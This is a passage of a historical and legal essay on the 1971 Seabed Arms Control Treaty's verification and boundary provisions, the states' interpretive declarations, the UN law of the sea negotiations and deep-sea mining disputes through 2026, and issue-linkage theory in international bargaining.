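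Even observation could cause trouble on a continental shelf. If a Soviet ship found an unexplained structure 60 miles off Nova Scotia, its crew might photograph it, take soundings or send down a submersible. An oil company looking for a place to drill would use similar equipment, so Canada could have trouble telling an inspection from an oil survey.

The 1958 convention on the continental shelf required the coastal state's consent for research there. If inspectors under the seabed arms treaty did not need consent, they could do things on the shelf that scientists could not. Requiring consent would give coastal states a say over military matters on their shelves, which both superpowers said coastal states did not have. A disclaimer could keep either rule from becoming a precedent, but the negotiators still had to choose one.

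Brazil, Argentina and Canada all had seats in Geneva and raised the problem there. Brazil submitted a working paper on control on 21 August 1969, before there was a joint draft, and another on settling disputes on 1 September. Its delegate pointed out in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1676th Meeting* (1969) that delegations in New York had received neither paper. Argentina argued repeatedly that a weapons treaty should not try to solve problems of the law of the sea, "either directly or indirectly". Canada concentrated on procedure. Its amendments set out the steps between a suspicion and an inspection and gave the coastal state a part in them, and the co-chairmen adopted most of this in April 1970.

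### What coastal states gained in Article III

The final text sets out the following procedure:

1. A party may observe activities beyond the sea-bed zone, provided it does not interfere with them.
2. If it still has reasonable doubts, it consults the party responsible for the activity.
3. If the doubts persist, it notifies the other parties, and those concerned agree on further checks, which may include inspection. Parties in the region, including any coastal state, have a right to take part.
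4. If nobody knows who is responsible, the party with doubts must first ask the parties in the region. If it still cannot find out, it may inspect the object, but it must invite those parties, including any coastal state, to join in.
5. If a serious question remains, a party may refer it to the UN Security Council.

The article requires states to carry out all these checks with due regard for rights under international law, including the freedoms of the high seas and coastal states' rights to explore and exploit their continental shelves.

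Coastal states therefore gained notice, a place in the consultations and explicit protection of their resource rights, but not a veto. Notice is required only after the first observation, so the Soviet ship could study the structure off Nova Scotia without telling Canada. If the owner remained unknown, the Soviet Union could then inspect the structure even if Canada declined to take part. The right to participate also seems to belong only to parties, so coastal states outside the treaty would be protected only by the general duty of due regard.

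Closer to shore, the right of observation does not apply. *Military Installations, Structures, and Devices on the Seabed* (1980), by the Italian international lawyer Treves, cites a Swedish proposal about who had the exclusive right to verify between a narrow territorial sea and the twelve-mile line. Roshchin, the Soviet delegate, rejected the proposal as redundant in July 1970.

When the co-chairmen presented the final text in Geneva, the American delegate said they had changed Article III again to make it "entirely neutral" on the law of the sea. One of the changes, the right of all interested parties to join consultations, worried Egypt. According to the US State Department's *Telegram 2766 From the Mission to the United Nations* (1970), the Egyptians feared that Israel could insist on consulting them about a suspected violation. Egypt might then have to agree to talk to Israel before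 it could go to the Security Council. The Egyptians made their support conditional on American and Soviet assurances that the treaty did not limit access to the Council.

### The vote of 7 December 1970

By late October, twenty Geneva delegations, including Argentina's, were ready to co-sponsor a General Assembly resolution commending the treaty. Brazil's foreign minister decided that his country would keep its promise to vote for the resolution but go no further. The US State Department telegram also reports that the co-chairmen had deleted a reference to the "freedoms of the seas" from the resolution's preamble, presumably because countries with wide claims disagreed about where those freedoms began. The treaty itself kept similar wording.

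The UN General Assembly's *1919th Plenary Meeting* (1970) records 104 votes in favour, with El Salvador and Peru against and Ecuador and France abstaining. El Salvador's delegate, Galindo Pohl, who also chaired the Seabed Committee's legal sub-committee, supported keeping nuclear weapons off the seabed. He would have preferred a coast-to-coast ban, partly because weapons inside the twelve-mile belt could contaminate the sea.

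His political objection was to using the 1958 convention on the territorial sea to define the boundary. He called the reference gratuitous and said it could suggest that the treaty was also meant to strengthen certain maritime claims. The Assembly was already considering a new conference on the law of the sea, which he expected to discuss the territorial sea.

Article IV was supposed to answer this objection, but Galindo Pohl did not mention it in explaining his vote. He may have doubted that a disclaimer could undo the political effect of more than a hundred governments endorsing a text with a twelve-mile line. If so, his worry was much like the Pentagon's in 1969.

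He also listed what he considered drafting errors, which he said had nothing to do with El Salvador's maritime claims. Some were minor. For example, he argued that the twelve-mile limit at the surface could not coincide with a twelve-mile limit on the seabed, because the seabed slopes. But even if the seabed fell steadily by 2,000 metres over that distance, the two limits would be only about 90 metres apart, and Article II in any case makes them the same.

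Peru's delegate, De Soto, gave different reasons. He said delegations had not had enough time to comment on the treaty's substance. He also called it a poor arms limitation measure because it allowed weapons in places where there were none. This was true of the coastal belt. He did not mention Peru's 200-mile claim in this short statement. Ecuador, which also claimed 200 miles, did not explain its abstention at the meeting, and neither did France.

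The 200-mile claims probably influenced all three Latin American governments but cannot fully explain the result. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Panama and Uruguay also had 200-mile claims of some kind and voted in favour, Chile with reservations. The disclaimer and the changes to Article III were at least enough to win their votes, though voting in favour did not commit them to sign.

Some other states that voted in favour also had reservations. Indonesia, a country of more than 13,000 islands, regarded the waters between them as part of the nation and had not joined the 1958 convention. It had voted differently in the First Committee, and its delegate, Sharif, said that supporting the resolution did not mean approving the treaty. He complained that the Geneva committee admitted no observers, so his government had not seen the text until the Assembly session began. Kuwait's delegate, Khanachet,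 said that the Seabed Committee should have debated the treaty paragraph by paragraph. These were objections to moving the negotiations to Geneva, so no wording in Article III or IV could have met them.

### Declarations by states that joined

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union are the treaty's depositaries, which means they receive signatures and ratifications and circulate any accompanying statements. Chile, Ecuador, El Salvador, Peru, Indonesia and Kuwait are not listed in the US State Department's *Status of the Seabed Disarmament Treaty* or the UK Government's *UK Depositary Status List*. Argentina and Brazil signed in September 1971, but Argentina did not ratify until 1983 and Brazil did not ratify until 1988.

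Several governments that did join added statements giving their interpretation of the treaty. Some concerned only the recognition of governments, such as those of the two Germanys and the two Koreas. The table groups the others by the right each government wanted to protect.

| Right protected | State and year | Declaration | Replies in the two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime claims in general | Argentina, 1971 and 1983 | References to high seas freedoms and shelf rights do not favour any position on maritime law | None |
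| Maritime claims in general | China, 1991 | The treaty does not prejudice its rights over its territorial sea or the adjacent waters and seabed | None |
| Control over observation | Brazil, 1971 and 1988 | "Observation" means only what is incidental to normal navigation | United States and West Germany disagreed |
| Control over observation | Yugoslavia, 1974 | Observers must notify the coastal state before working above its shelf | United States and Britain objected; West Germany said it conferred no extra rights |
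| Control over military objects on the shelf | Canada, 1972 | Only the coastal state may place weapons that the treaty does not ban there, and it may remove other states' devices | United States agreed that existing rights were unaffected; West Germany said it conferred no extra rights |
| Control over military objects on the shelf | India, 1973 | No other country may use its shelf for military purposes, and India may remove or destroy what others place there | United States said shelf rights were exclusive only for natural resources; West Germany said it conferred no extra rights |
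| Control over military objects on the shelf | Mexico, 1984 | No state may place any military equipment on its shelf, and Mexico may remove or destroy it | United States, West Germany and Australia disagreed |
| A free choice of boundary in later agreements | Italy, 1971 and 1974 | Each further seabed arms agreement should have a boundary suited to its purpose | None |

Argentina's declaration stays closest to the treaty. In it, Argentina quotes the Soviet and American assurances given in Geneva and treats them as a formal commitment. Argentina also explains that Article III mentions the continental shelf because resource rights were the ones verification was most likely to affect. Brazil's declaration also protects its sovereign rights in the waters and seabed off its coast, and the replies did not dispute that part.

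Brazil and Yugoslavia wanted more control over inspectors than Article III gave them. Under Brazil's interpretation, a ship could observe an installation it happened to pass but could not make a special trip to see it, so verification would have depended largely on chance. The United States replied in 1989 that parties could observe whether or not they were on a normal voyage, and that a coastal state could not restrict this on its own authority. Yugoslavia's demand for advance notice was more modest, but the United States and Britain rejected it both as an interpretation and as a reservation (an attempt to change the treaty's effect for one party). They said it was incompatible with the treaty's purpose and had come too late.

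The exchanges with Canada and India were odder because both sides agreed that the treaty left existing rights alone. Canada argued that nothing in the treaty gave foreign states a right to put non-nuclear weapons on its continental shelf. The United States responded by pointing to the preamble's reference to the freedoms of the high seas. It told India more directly that a coastal state's rights over its shelf were exclusive only for exploring and exploiting natural resources. India repeated its position in January 1974, and the United States repeated its own that June. The disclaimer had worked as intended, since neither side could use the treaty to prove its case, but they still disagreed about the law outside it.

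Mexico made the broadest claims. In its 1985 reply, the United States accepted that no party could put weapons of mass destruction on Mexico's continental shelf. It denied that general international law supported Mexico's ban on other military equipment, and it said the treaty did not deal with removing or destroying objects found on the seabed.

### Non-nuclear devices on another country's shelf

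The Seabed Treaty does not ban submarine-detection systems or conventional mines, so whether a foreign navy may put them on a country's shelf depends on the law of the sea. Governments had considered this before Malta's proposal. At the 1958 conference, Bulgaria proposed that coastal states should not build military bases on their own shelves, then withdrew the proposal in favour of an Indian one. The resulting convention does not mention military installations.

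Treves argued that under the traditional law, foreign states kept some freedom to place military objects on the continental shelf. A coastal state's rights there cover only exploring and exploiting resources, he reasoned, so the general freedom of the high seas applies to any foreign device that does not affect those rights. He found support in the 1958 debates and in the Soviet position of 1968. The lawyers E. D. Brown and William Burke rejected this view. Burke and Myres McDougal had argued in 1962 that military installations on the shelf should come under the coastal state's exclusive authority.

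Treves's argument fits the wording of the 1958 convention better, but it offers a coastal state only limited reassurance. A government cannot judge whether a device interferes with drilling unless it knows the device is there, and navies do not usually publish the positions of their listening equipment.

Mexico tried to get the 1974 session of the law of the sea conference to address the question. Its first proposal covered only military installations and devices on the shelf, and a revised version added other installations and devices. According to an account of the session by Stevenson, the former State Department legal adviser, and Bernard Oxman, which Treves cites, the United States seemed to think that arms control belonged in other forums and could complicate the negotiations. Five years earlier, Leonard had told the Geneva committee that a weapons treaty could not resolve the law of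 the sea. Each argument was reasonable on its own, but together they left Mexico with no forum in which to settle the question.

An article of the draft convention that Treves examined gave coastal states exclusive rights over artificial islands, over installations and structures for economic purposes, and over those that might interfere with the states' rights. He cites one lawyer, Clingan, who concluded that any other installation was lawful, military or not, and another, Fraser, who thought the article implicitly prohibited military installations. The draft also allowed states to exclude disputes about military activities from compulsory settlement, which made it less likely that a court would decide which reading was right.

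The 1982 Convention kept these provisions, and lawyers have since looked for an answer in its wording. The 1958 convention referred to "installations and other devices", but the corresponding articles of 1982 refer to "installations and structures". Some commentators conclude that a sonar system is only a device and so needs no permission. Oxford Public International Law (2015) notes that the Convention uses "device" elsewhere, which makes the word's absence from these articles look a little more deliberate. Still, changing one noun is weak evidence that governments settled such a sensitive dispute, and a device that interfered with drilling would cause the same trouble under either name.

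Later writers have not found a clear rule. Brubaker (2001) wrote that "indefiniteness" best characterises the law on foreign military activities in coastal states' maritime zones. CIMSEC's *Military Activities on the Continental Shelf* still treats foreign naval devices on the shelf as the difficult case, but considers most military uses of the deep seabed a freedom open to all states. One example is an American research project on containers that would lie on the ocean floor until activated, then rise and power unmanned vehicles or perform other missions.

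The negotiators thus kept jurisdiction out of the ban much more successfully than out of its enforcement. India and the United States could both promise to keep nuclear weapons off the Indian shelf while disagreeing about almost everything else there. Enforcement, however, required a rule about foreign ships and equipment, and several parties promptly interpreted the compromise in Article III in their own favour. The disagreement did little damage in the early years because nobody seriously tested the compromise. Treves reports that by the first review conference in 1977, no party had used any of the procedures beyond simple observation. Non-nuclear devices were a more likely source of conflict. He quotes Barry Buzan's warning that a dispute over the discovery of unsuspected military devices "could be quite serious" if both sides insisted on what they believed to be their rights.

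## What became of the common-heritage negotiation?

The Seabed Committee spent 1969 trying to agree on principles for owning and mining the seabed, and failed. Developing countries then turned to the General Assembly, where they had the votes. On 15 December 1969, while the weapons treaty was still under revision, the Assembly adopted resolution 2574 in four parts.

Part D was the moratorium on exploitation that Pardo had first suggested in 1967. It declared that, until an international regime existed, states and companies were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and nobody was to recognise claims to any of it. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, and the United States voted against.

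The moratorium imposed little burden at the time because no company could yet mine the deep seabed commercially. It applied only beyond the limits of national jurisdiction, which were still undefined, so a government that wanted to license drilling farther out could extend its claim. The resolution was also not binding, and the countries most likely to mine had voted against it.

Part A had more lasting consequences. In it, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to find out whether governments wanted a new conference on the law of the sea. The sponsors' first draft covered only the seabed, but the final text covered the subjects of all four 1958 conventions.

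### Washington's plan for a smaller conference

The United States had hoped to keep these subjects apart, just as it had kept weapons apart from resources. It wanted a short conference on the territorial sea, straits and fishing, based on the three articles it had drafted with the Soviet Union. The Seabed Committee would meanwhile go on discussing minerals.

Stevenson's December 1969 memorandum, *Preparations for New Law of the Sea Conference*, set out a plan to rescue this arrangement. Washington would announce early, and at a high level, that it favoured a 1971 conference on the three subjects alone, and would then ask the Assembly to call one the following autumn. Stevenson doubted that the three articles could win two-thirds of the votes at a conference, and after the defeat over resolution 2574 he expected trouble finding support even for the limited agenda.

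He also recognized that governments could see the small conference as "a power play to avoid settlement of the seabeds issue", after which the great powers would take the seabed for themselves. To show good faith, he wanted the United States to present detailed positions on the seabed's boundary and regime in March 1970. He admitted that the arguments for leaving the seabed out were "quite sophisticated", by which he probably meant that it would be hard to persuade others.

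One encouraging sign was that American experts visiting Africa had found governments generally sympathetic to a limited agenda, although the same countries' representatives in New York were following India's lead towards a broad one. Stevenson concluded that his team should deal directly with governments in their capitals, and his superiors approved a new office to co-ordinate the work. But the limited conference never met, and in December 1970 the Assembly instead called a conference on the whole law of the sea and made the Seabed Committee its preparatory body.

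### The American offer and the Declaration of 1970

Before that decision, Washington made developing countries a generous offer. *United States Oceans Politics* (Hollick, 1973) describes the American proposal of August 1970, which limited each coastal state's exclusive mineral rights to the seabed less than 200 metres deep. On the deeper parts of the continental margin, each coastal state would manage mining as a "trustee" for an international seabed authority. The authority would license mining in the deep ocean. A substantial part of the revenue from both areas would go to developing countries.

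The Pentagon strongly influenced the offer. The Defense Department still wanted a narrow continental shelf to protect its freedom of movement, and it proposed a well-funded international regime beyond the shelf to win over developing countries. The American oil industry was unconvinced. Government geologists had estimated that the country's continental margins held 180 to 220 billion barrels of recoverable petroleum liquids, and the companies wanted those under American jurisdiction. The department replied that 92 per cent of the world's continental margins lay off foreign shores, where companies might prefer dealing with an impartial authority to dealing with unpredictable governments.

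This was also issue linkage, since the US government offered money for poor countries in return for freedom of movement for navies. The offer did not last, and Hollick found that by 1973 the government had stopped insisting on the 200-metre limit under pressure from other countries and American companies. The Pentagon had withdrawn from the boundary dispute in 1972 to concentrate on straits.

On 17 December 1970, ten days after the vote on the Seabed Treaty, the Assembly adopted a Declaration of Principles on the seabed as resolution 2749. The vote was 108 to none, with 14 abstentions. The United States voted in favour and the Soviet Union abstained. Governments now formally described the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its resources, as the common heritage of mankind. No state could appropriate it. Exploitation had to benefit mankind as a whole, with particular attention to developing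 countries, under a regime that governments would establish by treaty. The Declaration left the boundary of the area to be decided later.

On military use, the Assembly again reserved the area "exclusively for peaceful purposes" without defining the phrase. It added that this would not affect disarmament measures that might apply to "a broader area". That wording suited the Seabed Treaty, whose ban started twelve miles from shore and so covered continental shelves that the Declaration did not. The Assembly also called for one or more agreements, as soon as possible, to put the principle into effect and help keep the seabed out of the arms race. This left the subject with the disarmament negotiators, who produced no second seabed treaty.

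### Malta's draft treaty of 1971

In 1971 Pardo drafted a complete alternative, the *Draft Ocean Space Treaty*, which Malta submitted to the Seabed Committee as a working paper. The draft covered far more than the seabed. Pardo had come to think that a regime for the deep ocean floor alone could not work, because fishing, shipping, drilling, research and pollution increasingly affected one another. He rejected both unregulated freedom on the high seas and unlimited sovereignty near the coast.

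Pardo now proposed a single limit for national jurisdiction, 200 miles from shore, for all purposes. He had once favoured a limit set at a depth of 200 metres or a distance of twelve miles, but the change was not sudden. Harris's *State Seabed Paper* shows that by 1969 Pardo had suggested 200 miles as a starting point for talks on the seabed boundary, a figure American officials considered "excessive and unacceptable".

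In return for the wider zone, coastal states would have accepted weaker powers beyond twelve miles, where navigation and other international interests had special protection. They would also have owed the international community a share, still to be fixed, of their revenue from natural resources within the 200-mile limit. Pardo explained candidly that most of the ocean's living and non-living resources lay inside the new limit. A state that could legitimately claim continental shelf farther out would have given it up for compensation.

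Pardo's proposal would have made everything beyond 200 miles, water as well as seabed, common heritage under international institutions with their own assembly, council, secretariat and court. He divided the member states into three categories that did not match the usual blocs, and a decision would have needed a majority in two of them. Most of the revenue distributed to states would have gone to countries with a gross national product below $800 a head. His reason was that money spent on common purposes, such as research and navigation aids, tended to help technologically advanced countries first.

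Only one general article in Malta's text, number 127, mentioned military uses, and the introduction acknowledged that some members might find this surprising. Pardo thought it "futile" to try to do more than safeguard the future. He expected that if the new institutions worked well, governments would eventually ask them to take on arms control in the ocean. In 1967 he had argued that an agreement on the seabed had to deal with military bases and ownership together. By 1971, with the Seabed Treaty already open for signature, he was prepared to build the institutions first and hope that governments would give them the military work later.

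### What each side traded

The conference opened in December 1973 and lasted nine years. Delegates negotiated a package deal, in which no part was final until the whole was agreed. They tried to reach consensus on each subject and voted only at the end, on a single convention. The Convention bars reservations unless one of its articles expressly allows them, so a government could not join for the fishing rights and opt out of the rules on straits.

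The table simplifies the main exchange. Many developing countries were also coastal states, and the Soviet Union and the United States had long coasts as well as large navies.

| Group | Main gains | Main concessions |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime powers | A twelve-mile limit on the territorial sea, passage through straits and archipelagos, and freedom to sail and fly outside territorial seas | Coastal control of resources out to 200 miles, and international control of deep-sea mining |
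| Coastal states | Fish, oil and other resources out to 200 miles, plus the continental shelf beyond where the margin is wider | No full sovereignty past twelve miles, and payments on minerals produced from the shelf beyond 200 miles |
| Developing countries as a group | Common-heritage status for the deep seabed, an authority to manage its minerals, and a claim on the revenue | Most of the valuable resources went to individual coastal states, and companies from rich countries could mine alongside the authority |

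The middle row explains much of the Convention's appeal. About 90 per cent of living marine resources are harvested within 200 miles of the coast, according to the White House's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994), which President Clinton sent to the Senate when he asked it to approve the Convention. The Convention put these resources under national control in an exclusive economic zone. Chile, Ecuador and Peru, which had been asking for 200 miles since 1952, got the resources, but foreign ships and aircraft kept their freedoms there. Archipelagic states such as Indonesia won recognition of the waters between their islands in exchange for letting foreign ships and aircraft through.

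The United States gained from both parts of this trade. Hollick had calculated in 1973 that if every country had a 200-mile territorial sea, the United States would gain more territory than any other. The economic zone gave it the resources of that area, while its navy remained free to operate off other countries' coasts.

The countries that depended most on the common heritage did worse. Every extension of the coastal zones reduced the area from which they might receive revenue. Under the American proposal of 1970, revenue sharing would have begun at a water depth of 200 metres. Under Article 82 of the Convention, coastal states owe payments only on production from the continental shelf more than 200 miles from shore. They pay nothing for the first five years of production at a site, after which the rate rises by one percentage point a year to a maximum of 7 per cent of the value or volume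 of production.

Pardo was disappointed with the Convention, and in a 1983 law review article he criticised it for giving coastal states so much of the ocean and leaving so little of value to the common heritage. He had proposed a 200-mile zone himself, but his version included revenue sharing inside the zone and allowed no continental shelf beyond it. Coastal states got the 200 miles without most of these conditions.

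### Why deep-sea mining became the obstacle

By the spring of 1975 the conference had a negotiating text on most subjects. Maw's *Testimony* (1976), a draft statement by the State Department official Carlyle Maw for a House subcommittee, describes substantial progress on almost every subject except the deep seabed. Maw called the mining regime "a major obstacle" to the whole treaty.

Leigh Ratiner, an Interior Department official who was to testify with him, set out the disagreement in more detail. The United States wanted guaranteed access to seabed minerals for states and their companies, on reasonable terms. Developing countries wanted a strong international authority that could mine through its own operating arm, the Enterprise, and control prices and production. Those controls mattered to countries that mined the same metals on land. The United States also wanted limits on the authority's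 powers and on how it made decisions, because developing countries would have a large majority in any assembly where each state had one vote.

Informal meetings early in 1976 brought the two sides closer. New draft articles would have allowed states and private companies to mine under the same basic terms as the Enterprise, and they dropped the reference to direct price and production controls. Ratiner cautioned that these articles had no official status and that the United States did not accept them as they stood. He also reported a widespread belief that 1976 was the last chance for serious negotiation, but the conference continued for another six years.

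The eventual compromise was a parallel system. A company that wanted to mine had to identify an area large enough for two operations and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority would reserve one part for the Enterprise or for developing countries and give the company a contract for the other. The company would therefore pay for the surveys that found the common share. The Convention also limited production, required companies to transfer technology, and required industrial countries to help finance the Enterprise.

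The Reagan administration would not accept this. The United States voted against the Convention when the conference adopted it on 30 April 1982, by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions. Because of the mining provisions, it decided the same year not to sign. In March 1983 President Reagan described the rules on traditional uses of the oceans as generally confirming existing law, and he proclaimed an American exclusive economic zone. Although the Convention was negotiated as a package deal, a country could stay outside it and still use the parts it liked.

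Most other industrial countries also stayed out at first, so the Authority risked coming into existence without the countries most able to pay for it or to mine. The UN Secretary-General started informal talks in 1990, and the Assembly adopted a new agreement on 28 July 1994, less than four months before the Convention entered into force. The White House papers list the main changes:

- The Agreement ended compulsory technology transfer and production controls.
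- States no longer had to finance the Enterprise, and its mining would follow the same rules as private mining.
- The United States, once a party, would have a guaranteed seat on the Authority's executive council, and the largest contributors would have to agree to financial decisions.
- The United States and a few allies could block the decision to put the Enterprise into operation.

These papers were written to win senators' votes, so they dwell on American gains. Still, it is clear that developing countries kept the principle of common heritage, the Authority and the reserved areas, but lost several of the powers they had hoped to use to build an industry of their own. They presumably accepted this because a regime without the industrial countries would have been worth even less. According to the State Department, the end of the Cold War and wider acceptance of free markets also helped.

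The concessions brought in most of the missing countries. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) lists 153 parties. The United States signed in 1994 but has never ratified it. Peru and El Salvador, the only countries to vote against the Seabed Treaty, are also missing from the list. In a declaration attached to the Agreement, Russia warned against paying for an organisation with nothing to do, citing expert opinion that industrial mining was at least ten to fifteen years away, an estimate that proved optimistic.

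### How little the Convention adds on military use

Article 141 of the Convention opens the international seabed to use "exclusively for peaceful purposes", and Article 88 also reserves the high seas for peaceful purposes. Neither article defines the phrase. Article 301 requires parties to refrain from any threat or use of force that would violate the UN Charter, which they were already obliged to do. A navy that considers its seabed sensors peaceful can therefore take the same position as the American delegate at Rio in 1968.

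The Authority cannot settle the matter either. Its mandate is to regulate exploration and mining, not to oversee all seabed equipment as Pardo had wanted, so it has no general power to ask who owns a listening device or to order its removal. A court might also be unable to settle it, because parties can exclude military disputes from compulsory settlement. In 1994 the American Secretary of State recommended that the United States do so if it joined the convention.

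The Convention does not ban any particular weapon. The Seabed Treaty still contains the specific prohibition on nuclear weapons on the ocean floor.

### Seabed mining in 2025 and 2026

The United States has begun to build a mining regime outside the Convention. Its legal basis is the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine in international waters. The Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) reports that as of April 2025 NOAA had issued exploration licences but had never received an application for commercial mining. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to speed up permitting for both exploration and commercial mining.

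Applications followed quickly. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, an October 2026 analysis by the news organisation Mongabay, covers the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich part of the Pacific between Mexico and Hawaii. Companies there have applied for or received American rights to an area about half the size of the one the international community has designated for mining. Some claims overlap with areas under contract from the Authority, and some with areas it reserves to benefit developing countries. Claims on the reserved areas threaten the part of the 1982 bargain that developing countries kept in 1994.

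The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, is the furthest along. In 2026 NOAA certified an exploration application from its American subsidiary, the first such certification under the 1980 law since Trump took office. Conservation groups sued on 30 September. One of the plaintiffs, the Center for Biological Diversity, accuses the agency of withholding documents from the public in its press release *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company said on 9 November that it expected a decision on its exploration licence and commercial permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

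The legal dispute is much the same as in 1982. In *U.S. Intervention on Agenda Item 8* (2025), a statement to the Authority's assembly, the American delegation described deep-sea mining as a freedom of the high seas and the Convention's mining rules as a contract that binds only the parties, not customary law. It argued that parties work through the Authority because the treaty requires it, so their participation does not show that they think non-parties must do the same. It also repeated a 1982 statement that American support for certain Assembly resolutions on seabed mining did not mean accepting the common heritage as a legal limit on mining, which would apply to its vote for the 1970 Declaration.

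The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, disagrees and has warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. The American argument is strong on the detailed rules, because a country does not owe royalties to an organisation it never joined. It is weaker on exclusive rights, because if the seabed belongs to no state, it is not obvious how one state can give a company a right to a site that others must respect. American law can keep other American companies away from the site, but a Chinese or Indian contractor of the Authority has no reason to obey it. The Authority's members have discussed asking the Convention's seabed court for an advisory opinion on activities outside the Convention.

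Meanwhile, the Authority has adopted regulations for exploring three types of mineral deposit but has not finished the rules for mining them. In 2021 Nauru used a treaty provision that required the Authority to complete those rules within two years, but the deadline passed in 2023 without them. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), delegates were still working on royalties, inspections, environmental standards and benefit-sharing. Forty-six countries now support a moratorium or precautionary pause, this time because of possible damage to deep-sea life.

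The International Seabed Authority (2026) decided on 24 July that commercial mining should not take place without agreed rules. It asked its secretariat for a road map for adopting them, which the council will consider at its next session, in 2027. Contractors are becoming impatient, and many blame the missing regulations for their having spent far less on exploration than planned. Two of them, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, have taken the Authority to the seabed court over how it investigates possible breaches of their contracts. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) identifies these as the first contentious cases the court has received.

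No company has applied to the Authority for permission to mine, and commercial seabed mining has not begun anywhere, so there have been no mining royalties for poor countries to share. Pardo called exploitation "imminent" almost sixty years ago. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) explains that governments are still negotiating how to divide any royalties and that the Enterprise is still in development.

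## Did keeping the negotiations apart help?

Governments signed the Seabed Treaty almost three years before the law of the sea conference opened. It is hard to tell whether they moved this quickly because they kept weapons apart from resources, since the two negotiations differed in many other ways. The theory of issue linkage helps somewhat by showing when combining two subjects should make agreement easier or harder. Much of this theory dates from around the end of the conference, which several of the scholars who developed it used as an example.

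### The arithmetic of linking two subjects

Most well-known linkages of the 1970s looked like attempts by countries to extend their bargaining power from one subject to another. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, drew another reason for linkage from the economics of exchange. If two countries care most about different issues, each can give way on what matters less to it, and they can reach agreements that would have failed if negotiated separately.

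Suppose country A wants a limit on a weapon and country B wants a share of some revenue. The table shows how much better or worse off each country would be than with no agreement. Neither country can pay the other to accept an agreement.

| Example | Proposal | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B dislikes the limit | Limit alone | +5 | −1 | B refuses |
| B dislikes the limit | Sharing alone | −3 | +4 | A refuses |
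| B dislikes the limit | Both together | +2 | +3 | Both accept |
| B also wants the limit | Limit alone | +3 | +1 | Both accept |
| B also wants the limit | Sharing alone | −4 | +6 | A refuses |
| B also wants the limit | Both together | −1 | +7 | A refuses |

When B dislikes the limit, neither measure would be agreed on its own, but both countries would accept the two together. When B also wants the limit, joining the measures prevents an agreement on the limit that both countries would have signed, because A loses more from the sharing than it gains from the limit. If payments were possible, B could solve this by paying A between 4 and 6. A would need at least 4 for the package to be as good as the limit alone, and B would prefer the limit alone if it had to pay more than 6.

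Even without payments, B may have a reason to insist on a package. If B asked for only half as much sharing, A would lose 2 from the sharing and B would gain 3. A would still have a net gain of 1, so it might accept the package rather than lose the limit. But A would have to believe that B was willing to give up its own gain from the limit, and B would have to be able to stop A from getting the limit without B.

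In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983), who was also preparing a book on the sea conference, treated the subjects of a negotiation as something negotiators can choose. Adding or removing a subject can make agreement possible, prevent it, or let one side use its power to benefit only itself. He cautioned that these effects may be hard to predict because of unforeseen connections between subjects and the work of negotiating them.

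Later writers have been just as cautious. In *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori (2004) study linkage as a way to get countries to co-operate on matters such as the environment, where each is tempted to leave the effort to others. Linkage may increase the number of countries co-operating on the environment, but they point out that it may also reduce the number co-operating on the linked subject. Jepsen writes in *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed* that pessimists fear package deals in climate talks lead negotiators to withhold information, keep switching between subjects and hold the talks hostage.

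The arithmetic does not explain why governments come to see two matters as belonging together. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, thought that changing knowledge was a large part of the reason. Governments may link subjects because they have learned that one affects the other (substantive linkage) or merely to gain leverage (tactical linkage). In a passage quoted in a blog post, *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), he considered the sea conference a case of "premature" packaging by weak countries. He wrote that ocean resources had nothing in common except their location "on or under the water".

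The blogger thinks Haas was badly wrong and that fishing, mining, passage and pollution belonged together, because each affected how far coastal states extended their control. A country with only a right to mine might send warships to protect its minerals and then use them to harass foreign ships. On this view, governments worried about expanding claims could not settle one right and leave the others for later.

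The blogger is more convincing on jurisdiction. Nitze and Pardo wanted very different things, but both expected limited rights at sea to grow into larger ones. Haas's description better fits the connection between weapons and revenue, since Pardo had never shown that a weapons ban depended on sharing royalties. The weapons treaty's boundary thus gave it a substantive link to the law of the sea, but the negotiators largely neutralised that link with the sea-bed zone and the disclaimer. The treaty's link to revenue was mostly tactical, so they could leave revenue out without making the ban unworkable.

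### How much faster was the weapons treaty?

Just under 23 months passed between the first Soviet draft and the signing of the Seabed Treaty. The Convention took more than 15 years from Malta's note to signature, and 27 years to entry into force. These figures make the contrast look larger than it was because they start at different stages. The table compares matching stages, treating the conference's negotiating text of spring 1975 as the Convention's first draft.

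| Period | Seabed Treaty | Law of the Sea Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Malta's note to signature | 3 years 6 months | 15 years 4 months |
| First draft to signature | 23 months | About 7½ years |
| Malta's note to entry into force | 4 years 9 months | 27 years 3 months |

By either measure, the Convention took about four times as long to reach signature as the seabed arms control treaty. Comparing 23 months with 15 years would make it eight times as long, but that would mix the two measures.

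Of the three differences, the one in entry into force is the least informative. The Seabed Treaty needed 22 ratifications, including those of the three depositaries, while the Convention needed 60. The UN Secretary-General (1989) reported that the Convention had 42 ratifications by that October and was already the main influence on what states did at sea. Some 108 states claimed a twelve-mile territorial sea. Tanzania had cut its claim from 50 miles to 12, and the United States, which had refused to sign the Convention, had extended its own from three miles to twelve in December 1988. In September 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly declared that the Convention's provisions on traditional uses of the oceans generally reflected international law. States were therefore following much of the Convention years before it entered into force in 1994, and the mining regime was the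 main part that had to wait.

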